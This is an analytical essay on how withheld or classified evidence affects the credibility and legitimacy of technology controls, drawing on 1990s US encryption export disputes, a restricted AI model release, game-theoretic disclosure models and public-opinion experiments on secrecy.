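# Secret evidence and the credibility of security justifications for technology controls

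## Why evidence for technology controls is kept secret

Governments and companies sometimes restrict the release, export or use of a technology because they expect it to harm national or public security. Such a restriction is a control, whether a law imposes it or a company adopts it voluntarily, and the claim that the control prevents harm is its security justification. The people who make this claim often withhold some of the evidence, so the public has to judge the control without it. Governments mostly withhold evidence by classifying it, which legally limits access to people with a security clearance and a need to know, while companies do not publish it.

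In the 1990s the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, defended limits on the export of strong encryption. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. NSA's deputy director, William Crowell, told a House committee in 1997 that lifting the limits at once would "ultimately result in the loss of intelligence". The public did not learn which intelligence, or how much. Best (1998) wrote in *The Encryption Debate*, a briefing paper for Congress, that security reasons ruled out a full public analysis of the government's need for intercepted messages. NSA still campaigned publicly for the limits, according to Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997), and had recently become less secretive, partly because the computer industry pushed it to explain itself.

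Anthropic, an AI developer, asked for a similar kind of trust in April 2026, when it gave only selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. The company described some that software makers had already repaired and withheld the details of many others until they were fixed. Anthropic was limiting its own product, whereas NSA was defending a legal limit on a whole industry. Disclosure by Anthropic would have helped anyone who wanted to attack the unrepaired software, while in NSA's case it would have damaged the agency's own future work.

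### Encryption controls up to 2000

Until the 1970s encryption in the United States was largely a military and diplomatic matter, and the government controlled its export through the munitions list, which covers military goods that need a State Department licence. Commercial demand then grew, and in 1977 the government issued the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM had developed and NSA had helped to revise. The revision cut the key from 128 bits to 56, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Each bit doubles the number of keys that an eavesdropper must try, and critics asked whether NSA had weakened the standard on purpose. From 1992 mass-market software qualified for easier export if its keys had only 40 bits, which gives about 65,000 times fewer possible keys than 56 bits. In April 1993 the White House proposed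 the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government kept a copy of each chip's key. This is a form of key escrow, in which somebody other than the user holds a spare key and gives it to officials who have legal authority to ask for it. The government adopted the scheme as a voluntary standard in February 1994, although almost all the written comments opposed it. Three months later the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw that finally ended the scheme, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015). In 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses, and for a time companies could export stronger products if they arranged for spare keys. Congress debated the controls without passing a law. The administration loosened them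 in 1998 and announced a much larger relaxation in September 1999. Under the resulting rules, which the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* dates to January 2000, companies could export encryption of any key length, after a technical review, to most users outside countries that the US government linked to terrorism.

### What a dangerous-capability test is

Controls on AI models rest largely on test results. In a dangerous-capability test, researchers set a model a task that an attacker or weapon-maker would need to carry out, and record how far it gets. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes how the institute's hacking tests grew harder. The institute began with questions in a chat window, then added "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately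 weak system and retrieve hidden text, and now also runs simulated attacks with many steps. An attacker who finds a flaw still needs an exploit, the code that makes use of it. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was most concerned by its new model's ability to turn flaws into components of an exploit and join these into a complete attack. A test result becomes a dangerous-capability finding when somebody concludes from it that the model could give serious help with an attack or a weapon. That takes judgement, because a score alone doesn't determine how much help counts as serious.

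### Reasons for withholding

Intelligence agencies keep evidence secret to protect the people who supply information and the techniques used to collect it. To prove that strong encryption would reduce the intelligence it collected, NSA might have had to reveal whose messages it was reading and which codes it could break. Those people could then have changed their codes. This is a reason to withhold names, targets, techniques and any example that would reveal them, but a weaker reason to withhold the general argument. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, set up a 16-member committee to study encryption policy. The 13 members with security clearances complained that participants in the debate often invoked classified information. After having access to classified material themselves, they concluded that people could reasonably conduct the debate without it, because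 the secret details mattered to particular operations and much less to the general direction of policy.

Classification rules determine how long this kind of secrecy lasts. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials may classify information about subjects including intelligence sources and methods, cryptology, weapons and the vulnerabilities of important systems, but only if they can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. They must also set a date or event for release. If they cannot determine an earlier one, the default is ten years, which they may extend to 25. Information that would reveal a human source or the key design concepts of a weapon of mass destruction can stay secret for longer. These periods can outlast a dispute about technology. Seven years passed between the announcement of the Clipper chip and the export rules of 2000, so evidence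 classified for ten years at the start of that dispute would have come out after it was over.

Evidence can also be an information hazard, which is true information that could cause harm if made public. The plainest example is a working method of attack. Secrecy in such cases can be short and end naturally, as when somebody repairs a software flaw. Anthropic promised to publish the specifics of each flaw after a fix. In the meantime, it posted a cryptographic hash, a code computed from the hidden text that will let readers check later that nobody has altered it. Most of the evidence may still be secret when people have to form a view. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reported that 99 per cent of the flaws had no fix at the time of writing.

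Companies sometimes withhold information that would not be dangerous to publish. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) criticised Anthropic for not disclosing how often its model reported flaws in code that had none. Readers need that figure to judge how dangerous the model is, and it is hard to see how it would help an attacker.

Weapons designs are a harder case because no repair makes them harmless, so secrecy is useful for as long as the knowledge remains scarce. The National Research Council describes a case in which a US court temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although its author had used publicly available sources. The court's order ended after a newspaper printed similar information. Information can remain classified even after it becomes public. Under the 2009 White House order, an unauthorised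 disclosure does not automatically declassify the same or similar information, so an official may still be unable to discuss in public what newspapers have already printed.

Commercial secrecy protects information that rivals could use, such as product designs, training methods or the names of customers. Government reviewers learn some of these secrets when they inspect a product. The National Research Council reports, for instance, that NSA offered to sign nondisclosure agreements with encryption companies that showed it their designs early. Protecting a company from rivals can justify hiding how it built a product, but is a much weaker reason to hide how dangerous the product is, unless disclosing the danger would reveal how the product was built. Commercial secrecy also has no fixed term, because the information stays valuable for as long as competitors lack it, and the company usually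 decides when it no longer needs protection.

The 2009 order forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. The White House's 1982 order on classification contained the same ban, so the rule was established by the time of the encryption dispute. Outsiders cannot easily enforce it. An official who classifies a document must state a reason on it, but may omit the reason if it would itself reveal something classified. The order's procedure for challenging an improper classification is for authorised holders, who can already see the information. Others can request a document, but they must argue for its release without knowing what is in it. The ban also does not cover a private developer's own test results, since the order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls.

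These motives can coexist, and a general appeal to national security does not distinguish between them. The National Research Council's committee concluded, partly from discussions with senior officials, that the two main purposes of export controls on encryption were to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let the government monitor and influence commercial products, since companies had to show their products to officials to get a licence. Evidence of lost intelligence is relevant mainly to the first purpose.

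### Secret evidence, secret criteria and secret decisions

Secrecy can cover the evidence for a control, the criteria officials use to judge that evidence, or the existence of the decision. An encryption company that was refused an export licence in the 1990s knew about the refusal, but not necessarily the reason for it. Some refusals rested on highly classified considerations that officials could not legally share with an applicant who had no clearance, and no independent body heard appeals. A company in that position can still publicise the refusal and describe the harm it has caused.

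The criteria for export approval were partly public. The State Department used a newsletter to publish technical conditions for the easy export of 40-bit software, and it could change them without asking for public comment. Outside this narrow range, companies had to guess. Officials sometimes declined to explain a refusal or to assure a company that a similar product would be approved. The National Research Council sets out an argument for leaving criteria vague. When rules are exact, companies go up to the limit or design their products around it, and regulators cannot list every undesirable act in advance. Critics answered that vagueness suited officials who wanted to change policy without the work and publicity of changing a regulation.

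A US executive order of June 2026 makes some criteria for AI models formally secret. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the order directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The scheme is voluntary and rules out mandatory licensing. Even so, an outsider with a model's complete test results could not check them against a threshold known only to people with security clearance.

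Secret decisions are harder to document, but encryption licensing produced something close to them. Officials told the National Research Council's committee that they approved nearly all applications. Companies told it that they had never submitted some products, because preliminary talks with officials had made clear that no licence would follow. These informal refusals did not enter the approval figures, and the public had no reason to know about them. The covered-model scheme may raise the same problem. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) describes the designation itself as classified and controlled by NSA's director, so it is uncertain whether the public would learn that a particular model had received it.

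### Credibility, legitimacy and political survival

A claim is credible to the extent that its audience has reason to believe it. A control is legitimate if the people it binds accept that the authorities made it properly, even if they dislike it. It survives politically if it stays in force despite pressure from legislators, courts, industry and the public. A government may convince people of a danger and still fail to get its control accepted or keep it in force.

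Suppose that a software company in 1996 wants to sell a product with strong encryption abroad. Its managers may believe NSA's claim that such products make foreign intelligence harder to collect. The National Research Council's committee accepted that claim, and recommended relaxing the controls progressively without abolishing them. Even though the managers find the claim credible, when the government refuses the export without giving reasons or allowing an appeal, they conclude that the process is arbitrary and the control has little legitimacy. The control stays in force because Congress does not remove it. By 2000, most of the restriction had gone. Kehl and colleagues, writing for a think tank that favours strong encryption, credit pressure from industry and public interest groups, along with growing evidence that foreign encryption was easy to obtain. Both could have contributed even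 if NSA was right about the intelligence it would lose.

It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether companies see the controls as legitimate. The National Research Council noted that case-by-case licensing depends on trust, because companies that distrust the regulator are likely to see as capricious the same judgements that others tend to accept. National security officials described their relations with encryption companies as relatively harmonious, but several of those companies would speak to the council's committee only in confidence. They feared that open criticism would count against their next licence application or defence contract. The committee therefore did not treat a lack of public complaint as support. It recommended that the government develop encryption policy through open public discussion, which it expected to increase acceptance and trust. It also called public consensus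 and government secrecy about private-sector information security "largely incompatible", in a passage quoted in Reason's *Confronting a Crisis*.

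## How far a claim with hidden evidence should persuade, and how far it does

People who cannot see the evidence for a control can still reason about the claim. They can estimate how likely the agency would be to issue such a warning if the danger were real, and how likely if it were not. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Under Bayes' rule, a person multiplies the odds they gave the danger before the warning by this ratio to get the odds they should give it afterwards. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however alarming the wording.

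### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not describe any real agency. Suppose that one in ten technologies of a certain kind is dangerous, so that a person starts with a belief of 10 per cent. The agency warns about 90 per cent of the dangerous technologies and 60 per cent of the harmless ones, perhaps because officials suffer more for missing a danger than for a needless warning. Out of 1,000 technologies, it warns about 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 540 of the 900 harmless ones, so only 90 of its 630 warnings are correct. Someone who hears a warning and nothing else should raise their belief from 10 to about 14 per cent:

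P(danger | warning) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.63 ≈ 0.14

This agency is competent, since it misses only one danger in ten. Its warnings persuade so little because it issues them so readily. People would learn more from its silence, because only 10 of the 370 technologies it does not warn about (less than 3 per cent) are dangerous.

Now suppose an outside reviewer sees the secret evidence and confirms 90 per cent of the real dangers and 10 per cent of the unreal ones. The reviewer will confirm 81 of the agency's 90 correct warnings and 54 of its 540 false alarms. After both statements, belief in the danger should be 81 out of 135, or 60 per cent. Almost all of the increase in belief comes from the reviewer, who is no better than the agency at spotting real dangers but much better at rejecting unreal ones. The calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent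 of the agency's. If the agency chose what the reviewer saw, and the reviewer therefore confirmed half the false alarms, belief would reach only 23 per cent.

A record of false alarms has the opposite effect. If people learn from past cases that the agency warns about 80 per cent of harmless technologies rather than 60, its warning alone should raise their belief only from 10 to about 11 per cent. An agency known to warn about only 20 per cent of harmless technologies, however, would raise belief to 33 per cent without showing anybody its evidence. Outsiders can learn the record only if somebody checks the old claims, and a successful control makes that harder, because a correct warning may look like a false alarm once the control has prevented the harm.

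A weak warning can still justify a control if the possible harm is large enough. If a control would prevent the harm completely, then at a belief of 10 per cent it is worth having when the harm is at least ten times as costly as the control. If the agency's warning raises that belief to 14 per cent, the harm need only be about seven times as costly. The warning therefore changes the right decision only when the harm is between about seven and ten times the cost of the control. If the harm would be a hundred times the cost, the control is worth having even without the warning. That argument depends on the estimate of harm, which often comes from the same agency and the same secret evidence.

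### Cheap talk by an interested expert

The example took the agency's 90 and 60 per cent as given. Economists have studied where such numbers come from by asking what an expert would choose to tell people who cannot check it. They call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener cannot verify it. A bare assertion that secret evidence supports a control is close to cheap talk, at least if the officials expect no penalty for being wrong.

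The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A well-informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The receiver knows that the two want somewhat different things. In equilibrium, when neither side could gain by changing its behaviour, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in.

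A numerical example shows why. Suppose danger ranges from 0 to 10, with every level equally likely, and legislators want a control's strictness to equal the danger. The agency wants it one point stricter, because it would be blamed for an attack but would not bear the cost of lost exports. If legislators believed exact figures, an agency that observed a danger of 5 would report 6. Legislators would learn to subtract a point, the agency would add another, and exact figures would soon carry no information.

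The agency can still credibly send two broad messages, "low" if the danger is below 3 and "high" if it is above 3. Legislators then set strictness to the average danger in that range, either 1.5 or 6.5. When the danger is exactly 3, the agency would like a strictness of 4, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the messages. Above 3 it prefers the response to "high", and below 3 it prefers the response to "low", so it has no reason to lie. But "high" covers everything from 3 to 10, and an honest agency has no believable way to tell legislators that a danger is a 9.

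How much the agency can convey depends on how far its aims differ from those of its audience. If it wanted a control only half a point stricter than legislators did, it could credibly send three distinct messages, dividing the scale at about 1.3 and 4.7. If the difference were 2.5 points or more, nothing it said would be informative. Crawford and Sobel prove more generally that, under certain assumptions, the audience can expect to do better as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

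In this model, critics can discount an agency's warnings without accusing it of lying if they show that it has its own reasons to want a strict control. The National Research Council found that encryption export controls also let the government monitor and influence commercial products, which could give an agency such a reason. An agency with a second use for a control will want it to be stricter than the danger alone warrants, so a listener who knows this should expect the agency to report "high" in a wide range of cases.

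The model leaves out much that could make an agency more careful. It describes a single exchange, whereas intelligence agencies deal with the same legislators for decades and may lose influence if they exaggerate. Officials may also face penalties for false statements. These risks would discourage exaggeration only if somebody eventually found out what the evidence was.

### When silence counts against a speaker

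A different group of models covers speakers who can show their evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this approach to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom, in which the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Their main result is that the speaker reveals almost everything, because the audience interprets silence as bad news for the speaker's case.

Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one model has lower lifetime costs. A sensible customer will wonder about the charts the salesman left in his bag. The same reasoning applies to an agency that wants the public to accept a control. Suppose its evidence has a strength from 1 to 5, and everybody knows it has some. An agency with evidence of strength 5 will publish it. Silence then implies a strength of 4 or less, with an average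 of 2.5, so an agency at 4 will also publish to avoid being judged average. Silence now implies 3 or less, and an agency at 3 publishes for the same reason. This continues until only an agency at 1 has nothing to gain by publishing, so the audience can infer from silence that the evidence is as weak as possible.

Economists call this unravelling. It works only if the audience knows that the speaker has evidence and is free to show it without much harm. If those conditions held for security claims, an agency that said "we cannot show you" would in effect be admitting that it had little to show.

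Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would affect the share price but not the company's future earnings. In one, investors do not know whether the manager has any information, so they cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news. Investors therefore treat silence as only mildly bad news, and a manager with a poor forecast can pass for one who has none.

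Another invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose the strength of an agency's case is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the audience sees a 50 per cent chance that the agency has evidence it is free to show. Agencies that cannot show anything have an average case of 5. An agency that can show its evidence will publish it if the case is stronger than about 4.1 and hide it otherwise, and the audience will correctly infer from silence an average strength of about 4.1. If the audience sees a 90 per cent chance that the agency could show evidence, it will infer about 2.4 from silence. If it sees only a 10 per cent chance, it will infer about 4.9, which is close to the 5 it would assume with no information.

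Classification puts security claims near that last figure. An agency may be legally unable to show what it has, whether that is overwhelming evidence from a human source, a few ambiguous reports, or only a general theory about what would happen if the technology spread. In all three cases, it can truthfully say that it cannot discuss the matter. Since the law often protects the existence of evidence as well as its content, the public cannot tell these cases apart, and the agency's silence is not evidence for or against its claim.

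This protects honest agencies from an unfair inference, but it also protects weak claims. The protection should be smaller when the agency itself decides what is secret. In the simple model, chance determines whether the agency may publish, but in practice the agency making the claim often classifies the evidence too, and outsiders have little power to challenge its decision. If officials classify weak evidence more readily than strong evidence, an audience that knew this should move some of the way back towards unravelling and treat "we cannot show you" as a bad sign. But the audience also has a reason to be less suspicious, because the best evidence may come from the most sensitive sources, which would make the strongest claims the hardest to document in public.

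Even partial disclosure can leave the audience unable to tell whether the hidden evidence is good. On the day Russia began its full invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, President Biden said that the United States had been transparent and had shared declassified evidence of Russia's plans. Just Security's *Ukraine and the New Politics of Faux Transparency* disputes this. Officials did sometimes publish satellite pictures to support claims about troop movements. But when they claimed that Russia was preparing false pretexts for war, they published only their conclusions and cited the need to protect sources and methods. An honest agency would do this if it could safely release its pictures but not its intercepted conversations, and an agency with good evidence on troops and poor evidence on pretexts could have done the same.

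Companies have less excuse for withholding evidence, because classification law does not usually cover their test results. An AI developer has reason to withhold a working attack method whatever the results were, because others could misuse it. Schneier on Security criticised Anthropic for leaving out the rate of false reports. The risk of misuse does not explain that omission, so readers have more reason to suspect that the figure is unflattering.

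Knowing whether evidence exists would help the audience, even if they couldn't see it. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye studied a market in which each investor has some chance of finding out whether a company has received information. The higher that chance, the more willing the company is to disclose weak news. By the same logic, if somebody could confirm only that an agency holds relevant evidence and that the law forbids its release, agencies without evidence would find it harder to use secrecy as an excuse.

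### Experiments with a "secret" label

These models describe what a careful listener should infer, but psychologists have found that ordinary readers often treat secrecy as a sign of quality. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on American foreign policy and proposes that people use secrecy as a mental shortcut for judging quality. In one, participants making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to secret information than to public information.

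Another experiment used two real government papers from 1995 on whether the United States should try to stop a sale of fighter jets from Belarus to Peru. The State Department's paper supported intervention and the National Security Council's opposed it, according to a summary by the Lowy Institute. The researchers told some participants that the first paper had been classified at the time and others that the second had been. On average, participants rated a paper's information as higher in quality when they believed it had been classified. Because each paper was described as classified to some participants, neither its argument nor its source can explain the difference.

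The remaining experiment most resembles a dispute about a technology control, because it also asked participants about the decision. Participants read a 1978 National Security Council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan and learned that the council had used it to decide what to do. *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013) reprints the researchers' account of the results. People who thought the memo had been secret considered it more useful, important and accurate than people who thought it had always been public did. They also considered the council's actions wiser.

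The researchers wrote in The New York Times that people inflate the value of secret information simply because it is secret. The experiments show that the label changed people's judgement, but it is less clear that they were mistaken. Readers of Schneier's post suggested that a sensible person might trust a once-secret paper more because officials may write more frankly when they do not expect the public to read their work, and because a secret paper can draw on secret sources as well as every public one. If either is generally true, the label is some evidence of quality, though weak, and people who knew nothing about fighter jets in Peru had little else to judge by. One commenter who had read the full paper reported that the researchers chose obscure subjects because they expected people to have already formed opinions on familiar ones.

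A larger difference from a typical security justification is that participants in the fighter-jet studies could read the documents. Someone who hears that secret evidence supports a limit on encryption has only the claim that a document exists. The label might then matter more, since there is no text to compete with it, or less, since nothing shows that the text is any good. Extending their findings, the researchers speculated that the secrecy of the NSA's surveillance programmes led the public to assume that the information was valuable, but the experiments did not test this.

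### Secret operations and their results

People can trust secret information and still object to their government acting in secret. In *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick (2020) tested how much Americans object to secret military and financial operations abroad. She ran three online survey experiments in November 2018, each with about 1,000 adults chosen to match the US population. Every participant read about two invented crises, one involving a repressive dictator and the other a civil war that threatened to spread. The government told the public about its response to one crisis and kept its response to the other completely secret. Participants rated their approval from 1 to 7 before and after learning whether the operation had succeeded.

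The third experiment added that military experts agreed secrecy would not affect the outcome. The effects, in points on the seven-point scale, were:

| Experiment | Effect of secrecy before the result was known | Effect of secrecy afterwards | Effect of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: secret operation | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| 2: secret operation, with some participants told that the public opposed it | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
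| 3: operation kept secret for no military advantage | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

Across Myrick's statistical models, success affected approval 2.5 to 6.5 times as much as secrecy did, and she concluded that the public has only a weak preference for transparency. Participants might have given the result extra weight because they learned it separately, just before the final question, so she repeated the first experiment with another 1,000 people who saw all the information before giving a single rating. Secrecy had an even smaller effect in that version. Secrecy also didn't lower approval any more when the government sent troops instead of money and weapons, or when four-fifths of the public opposed intervention. Public opposition lowered approval by about 0.3 points before participants knew the result, whether or not the operation was secret.

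For technology controls, the ratings people gave before they knew the result are probably the better guide. A successful raid produces visible results within months, but a successful export control prevents an attack or keeps enemy messages readable, and the public may never learn that it worked. Governments that restrict technology therefore cannot count on success to win back the approval they lose through secrecy, which was more than half a point in each of Myrick's experiments.

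In the third experiment, secrecy reduced approval about one and a half times as much when participants learned that it served no military purpose. Similarly, the National Research Council's cleared members told the public in 1996 that people could reasonably debate encryption policy without the classified details. If participants in a policy debate react as Myrick's did, continued secrecy should lose the government more support after such a statement, even among people who accept that the danger is real.

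A later study, Myrick's (2023) *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, found that the stated reason for secrecy also matters. Myrick surveyed American adults about international agreements and varied the government's explanation for negotiating in private. People generally disliked the secrecy. *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, a German experiment with a representative panel, similarly found that closed negotiation reduced public support for the resulting policy. Myrick's respondents were more willing to accept secrecy if the talks involved sensitive information or if privacy made an agreement more likely, and less willing if the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. Officials who cite intelligence sources are therefore giving one of the explanations the public finds most acceptable, so an agency has a reason to cite them even when it mainly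 wants to avoid an argument.

These findings are compatible with the secrecy heuristic because the researchers asked different questions. Travers and colleagues asked how good a secret document was, and Myrick asked whether people approved of a government that kept its own actions secret. A person could believe that the NSA's secret evidence was excellent and still resent the agency for not sharing it. For technology controls, the "secret" label may make a claim more credible while the secrecy makes the control less legitimate.

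### Unnamed officials and outside checks

Much secret information reaches the public through officials who speak to reporters anonymously. *In the Name of National Interest*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, San Diego, examined news articles about American drone strikes and found that 43.8 per cent of quotations came from anonymous sources. Most of what these sources said was neutral or favourable to government policy. A reader might expect such statements to persuade nobody, since the speaker's reputation is not at risk and the government benefits from the story.

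*Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) found otherwise in two survey experiments on nationally representative samples. Messages about covert action increased support for the government's action more when they came from unnamed officials than when they came from named ones. Party loyalty did not explain the difference. The study's explanation is that people took the anonymous message as a sign that the operation was succeeding, which fits Myrick's finding that people care most about success.

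The dissertation offers a theory of why people believe these leaks. A government has more reason to punish an official who reveals a real secret than one who invents a story, because only the real leak weakens its control over secrets. It is also tempted to let flattering stories out whether or not they are true, so it prosecutes only some accurate leaks. Readers cannot tell an authorised story from a real breach. As long as some anonymous sources risk punishment to tell the truth, the others can benefit from their credibility. In terms of the models above, the possibility of punishment makes leaks look less like cheap talk than they are.

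Independent evidence can correct such impressions. After meeting the North Korean leader, Kim Jong-un, in June 2018, President Trump declared that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat. Within months, news organisations reported on commercial satellite images that showed 13 hidden missile bases there. In survey experiments, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021, *Private Eyes in the Sky*) found that commercial satellite images changed people's views, weakening or strengthening the effect of the government's statements depending on what the images showed. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, since an agency's claim becomes more believable when an independent source that could have contradicted it agrees with it.

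A satellite company can photograph a missile base without the government's permission, but few outsiders can independently check intercepted messages or tests on an unreleased AI model. Confirmation then has to come from someone the secret-holder allows to see the evidence, and a general audience may not look closely at what that person saw. *Credible Surrogates* (2026) reports two randomised experiments on who could best argue for American intervention abroad. Participants responded more favourably to invented outsiders, such as think-tank staff and human rights advocates, than to real politicians. Some of that difference may come from opinions people already held about the politicians. Even so, the invented outsiders persuaded people through their credentials and how they described the issue. The reviewer in the worked example earned belief by rejecting nine false alarms in ten, and a job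 title alone cannot show that a reviewer does this.

### Why secrecy can reassure the public and alienate experts

Non-specialists usually cannot judge a security claim independently, so one of the few clues they have is that officials classified the evidence. But engineers who work on the technology may know that foreign companies already sell the same product, or remember an earlier warning that came to nothing. They can also often tell which parts of the case an agency could publish without revealing a source, and they notice when it publishes none of them.

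The worked example can represent both reactions. An agency issues its warning, which on its own would raise belief from 10 to 14 per cent, but publishes no evidence. One listener thinks officials classify mainly the serious cases. She guesses that the agency would withhold all its evidence for 90 per cent of its correct warnings and 60 per cent of its false alarms, so the secrecy should raise her belief further, to 20 per cent. An engineer thinks officials use secrecy to avoid arguments they would lose. He guesses 50 per cent for correct warnings and 90 per cent for false alarms, so his belief should fall to about 8 per cent, below the 10 per cent he started with. Both reason correctly from their assumptions, but they disagree about how officials use secrecy, and they could settle that only by looking at cases in which the evidence later came out.

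The engineer's financial interest adds to the difference. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a message carries less information as the aims of the two sides move apart. A software company that stands to lose its foreign sales wants much looser controls than NSA does, so the agency has more reason to exaggerate to it and the company has more reason to discount what it hears. An ordinary citizen who sells nothing abroad may want roughly what the agency wants. The company's distrust can be reasonable, but its interest also gives it a motive to claim more doubt than it feels, so a legislator who hears an exporter dismiss a secret warning has reason to allow for the exporter's interest as well as the agency's.

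This account of the experts is mostly theory. In the experiments described here, researchers asked general audiences about jet sales, foreign interventions and trade or security agreements, but not about restrictions on encryption, AI models or any other technology. The participants had no product to lose. In most cases they heard a single claim, so the results cannot show how trust changes after an agency has been wrong several times. Neither Myrick nor Travers and colleagues tested the situation that matters most for technology controls, in which the restriction is public, the people it binds can see what they lose by it, and only the evidence is secret.

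Researchers could test the argument above directly by describing a proposed limit on an AI model to a sample of the public and a sample of software engineers. They could tell each participant, at random, that the supporting evidence was public, classified, or classified but confirmed by an outside reviewer, and then ask separately whether the danger was real and whether the government had acted properly. If the argument is right, the word "classified" should raise belief among the public and lower it among the engineers. The reviewer's confirmation should matter most to the engineers, provided that they learn how often that reviewer has declined to confirm a claim.

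## Closed briefings to Congress and the fate of encryption controls

In a closed briefing, an agency presents classified or confidential evidence to legislators or officials who may not repeat it. The NSA and other agencies used such briefings in the 1990s to defend export limits on encryption. Three times between 1994 and 1999, at least one House committee approved a bill to relax the limits, and each time a committee responsible for defence or intelligence rewrote it. The administration then relaxed the limits itself.

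### How a closed briefing works

In July 1999, the House Armed Services Committee considered H.R. 850, a bill to remove most export controls on encryption. *U.S. Encryption Policy* (1999) is the transcript of its public hearings. On 1 July, members heard only John Hamre, the deputy secretary of defense, and Barbara McNamara, NSA's deputy director. On 13 July, they heard the attorney general, the director of the FBI and a Commerce Department official, with two company executives to follow. The chairman, Floyd Spence, announced that NSA would give a detailed classified briefing the next week, before the committee met to amend the bill and vote. NSA would therefore speak both first and last, and the companies would not hear its final argument.

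Spence invited his colleagues on the committee. Classification keeps out most company engineers and campaigners, and members' aides without clearance. Yet an engineer who sells encryption abroad may be the most likely to notice a mistake in the briefing. When Curt Weldon, a supporter of the controls, asked Hamre for a classified session on terrorists' use of encryption, he remarked that the industry representatives in the audience were shaking their heads.

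After a closed briefing, members of Congress can announce their conclusions but not the evidence. Steven Kuykendall asked in writing what extra staff, equipment and research the Defense Department would need as strong encryption spread. The published answer is one line stating that the information is classified and in the committee's files. A member who had read the full answer could not use the cost figure in a public debate, whether it was high or low.

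Opponents also cannot answer a claim without knowing its details. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told the committee that foreign encryption products were less reliable than their makers claimed, and offered to give some of his reasons in a closed session. If he had named the products, American competitors could have tested them. Norman Sisisky, the next member to speak, observed that the rest of the story would have to wait for a closed hearing. He said he agreed with Freeh anyway, and that if he had to err, he would err on the side of public safety.

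Members then vote on a technical subject that many of them do not understand. Herbert Bateman admitted that encryption was technically beyond him and said he would follow the advice of security officials, even at some economic cost. Neil Abercrombie argued that the public should take the witnesses' repeated need for a classified hearing as a sign that the issues were serious. Participants in Travers and colleagues' experiments similarly treated secrecy as a sign of quality.

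A closed briefing is still better evidence than a bare assertion, because members see some of the material and can ask questions. But the NSA chooses the material, and no rival expert is there to challenge it. In the earlier worked example, a reviewer's confirmation was much weaker evidence when the agency had chosen what the reviewer saw.

### The Cantwell bill

In November 1993, Maria Cantwell, a representative from Washington State, introduced a bill to relax the limits on encryption exports. Banisar (1993), in *HR 3627 Encryption Exports Removed*, circulated her press release, which presented the bill as a way to expand export markets for American computer and software companies. The bill had little formal support at first, with four co-sponsors by February 1994 according to a summary by EFF (1994), a digital rights group.

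On 18 May the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the proposal by voice vote, as part of a larger bill to renew export-control law. Odessey (1994), in *Encryption Dispute Persists as Export-Control Bill Advances*, reported that the Clinton administration opposed the encryption provision. The bill then went to the House Intelligence Committee, which removed the relaxation on 14 June. The campaign group Voters Telecomm Watch described the bill as "gutted" in its timeline, *HR 3937 now a dead end; House Rules Comm results* (1994). The group also pointed out that the Foreign Affairs Committee had passed the full-strength version after public hearings.

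The Intelligence Committee's vote was unanimous, according to *Cantwell bill outcome* (Bukys, 1994). When Bukys, of the University of Rochester, telephoned the committee, an aide repeated the general case about national security and law enforcement. Campaigners suspected that NSA had persuaded the committee. They may have been right, but the committee worked on its version of the bill behind closed doors, so outsiders could not tell what NSA had said, or whether members had learned anything new or had agreed with the agency from the start.

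### The vote of 45 to 1

Robert Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, made a stronger attempt in February 1997 with the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, H.R. 695. It gained over 245 co-sponsors, a majority of the House. Best records that the Judiciary, International Relations and Commerce committees approved it with only minor changes. The National Security Committee (now Armed Services) and the Intelligence Committee reversed it in September after briefings by the NSA and other agencies.

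The House National Security Committee adopted its amendment on 9 September by 45 votes to 1. The committee's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act of 1997* (1997) sets out the new text, under which the President would set the maximum strength of encryption that companies could export without a licence and review it every year. The Commerce Department would need the defense secretary's agreement to its export decisions, and courts could not review them. The committee then recommended the amended bill to the House. It would have put into statute the controls that the original bill was written to remove.

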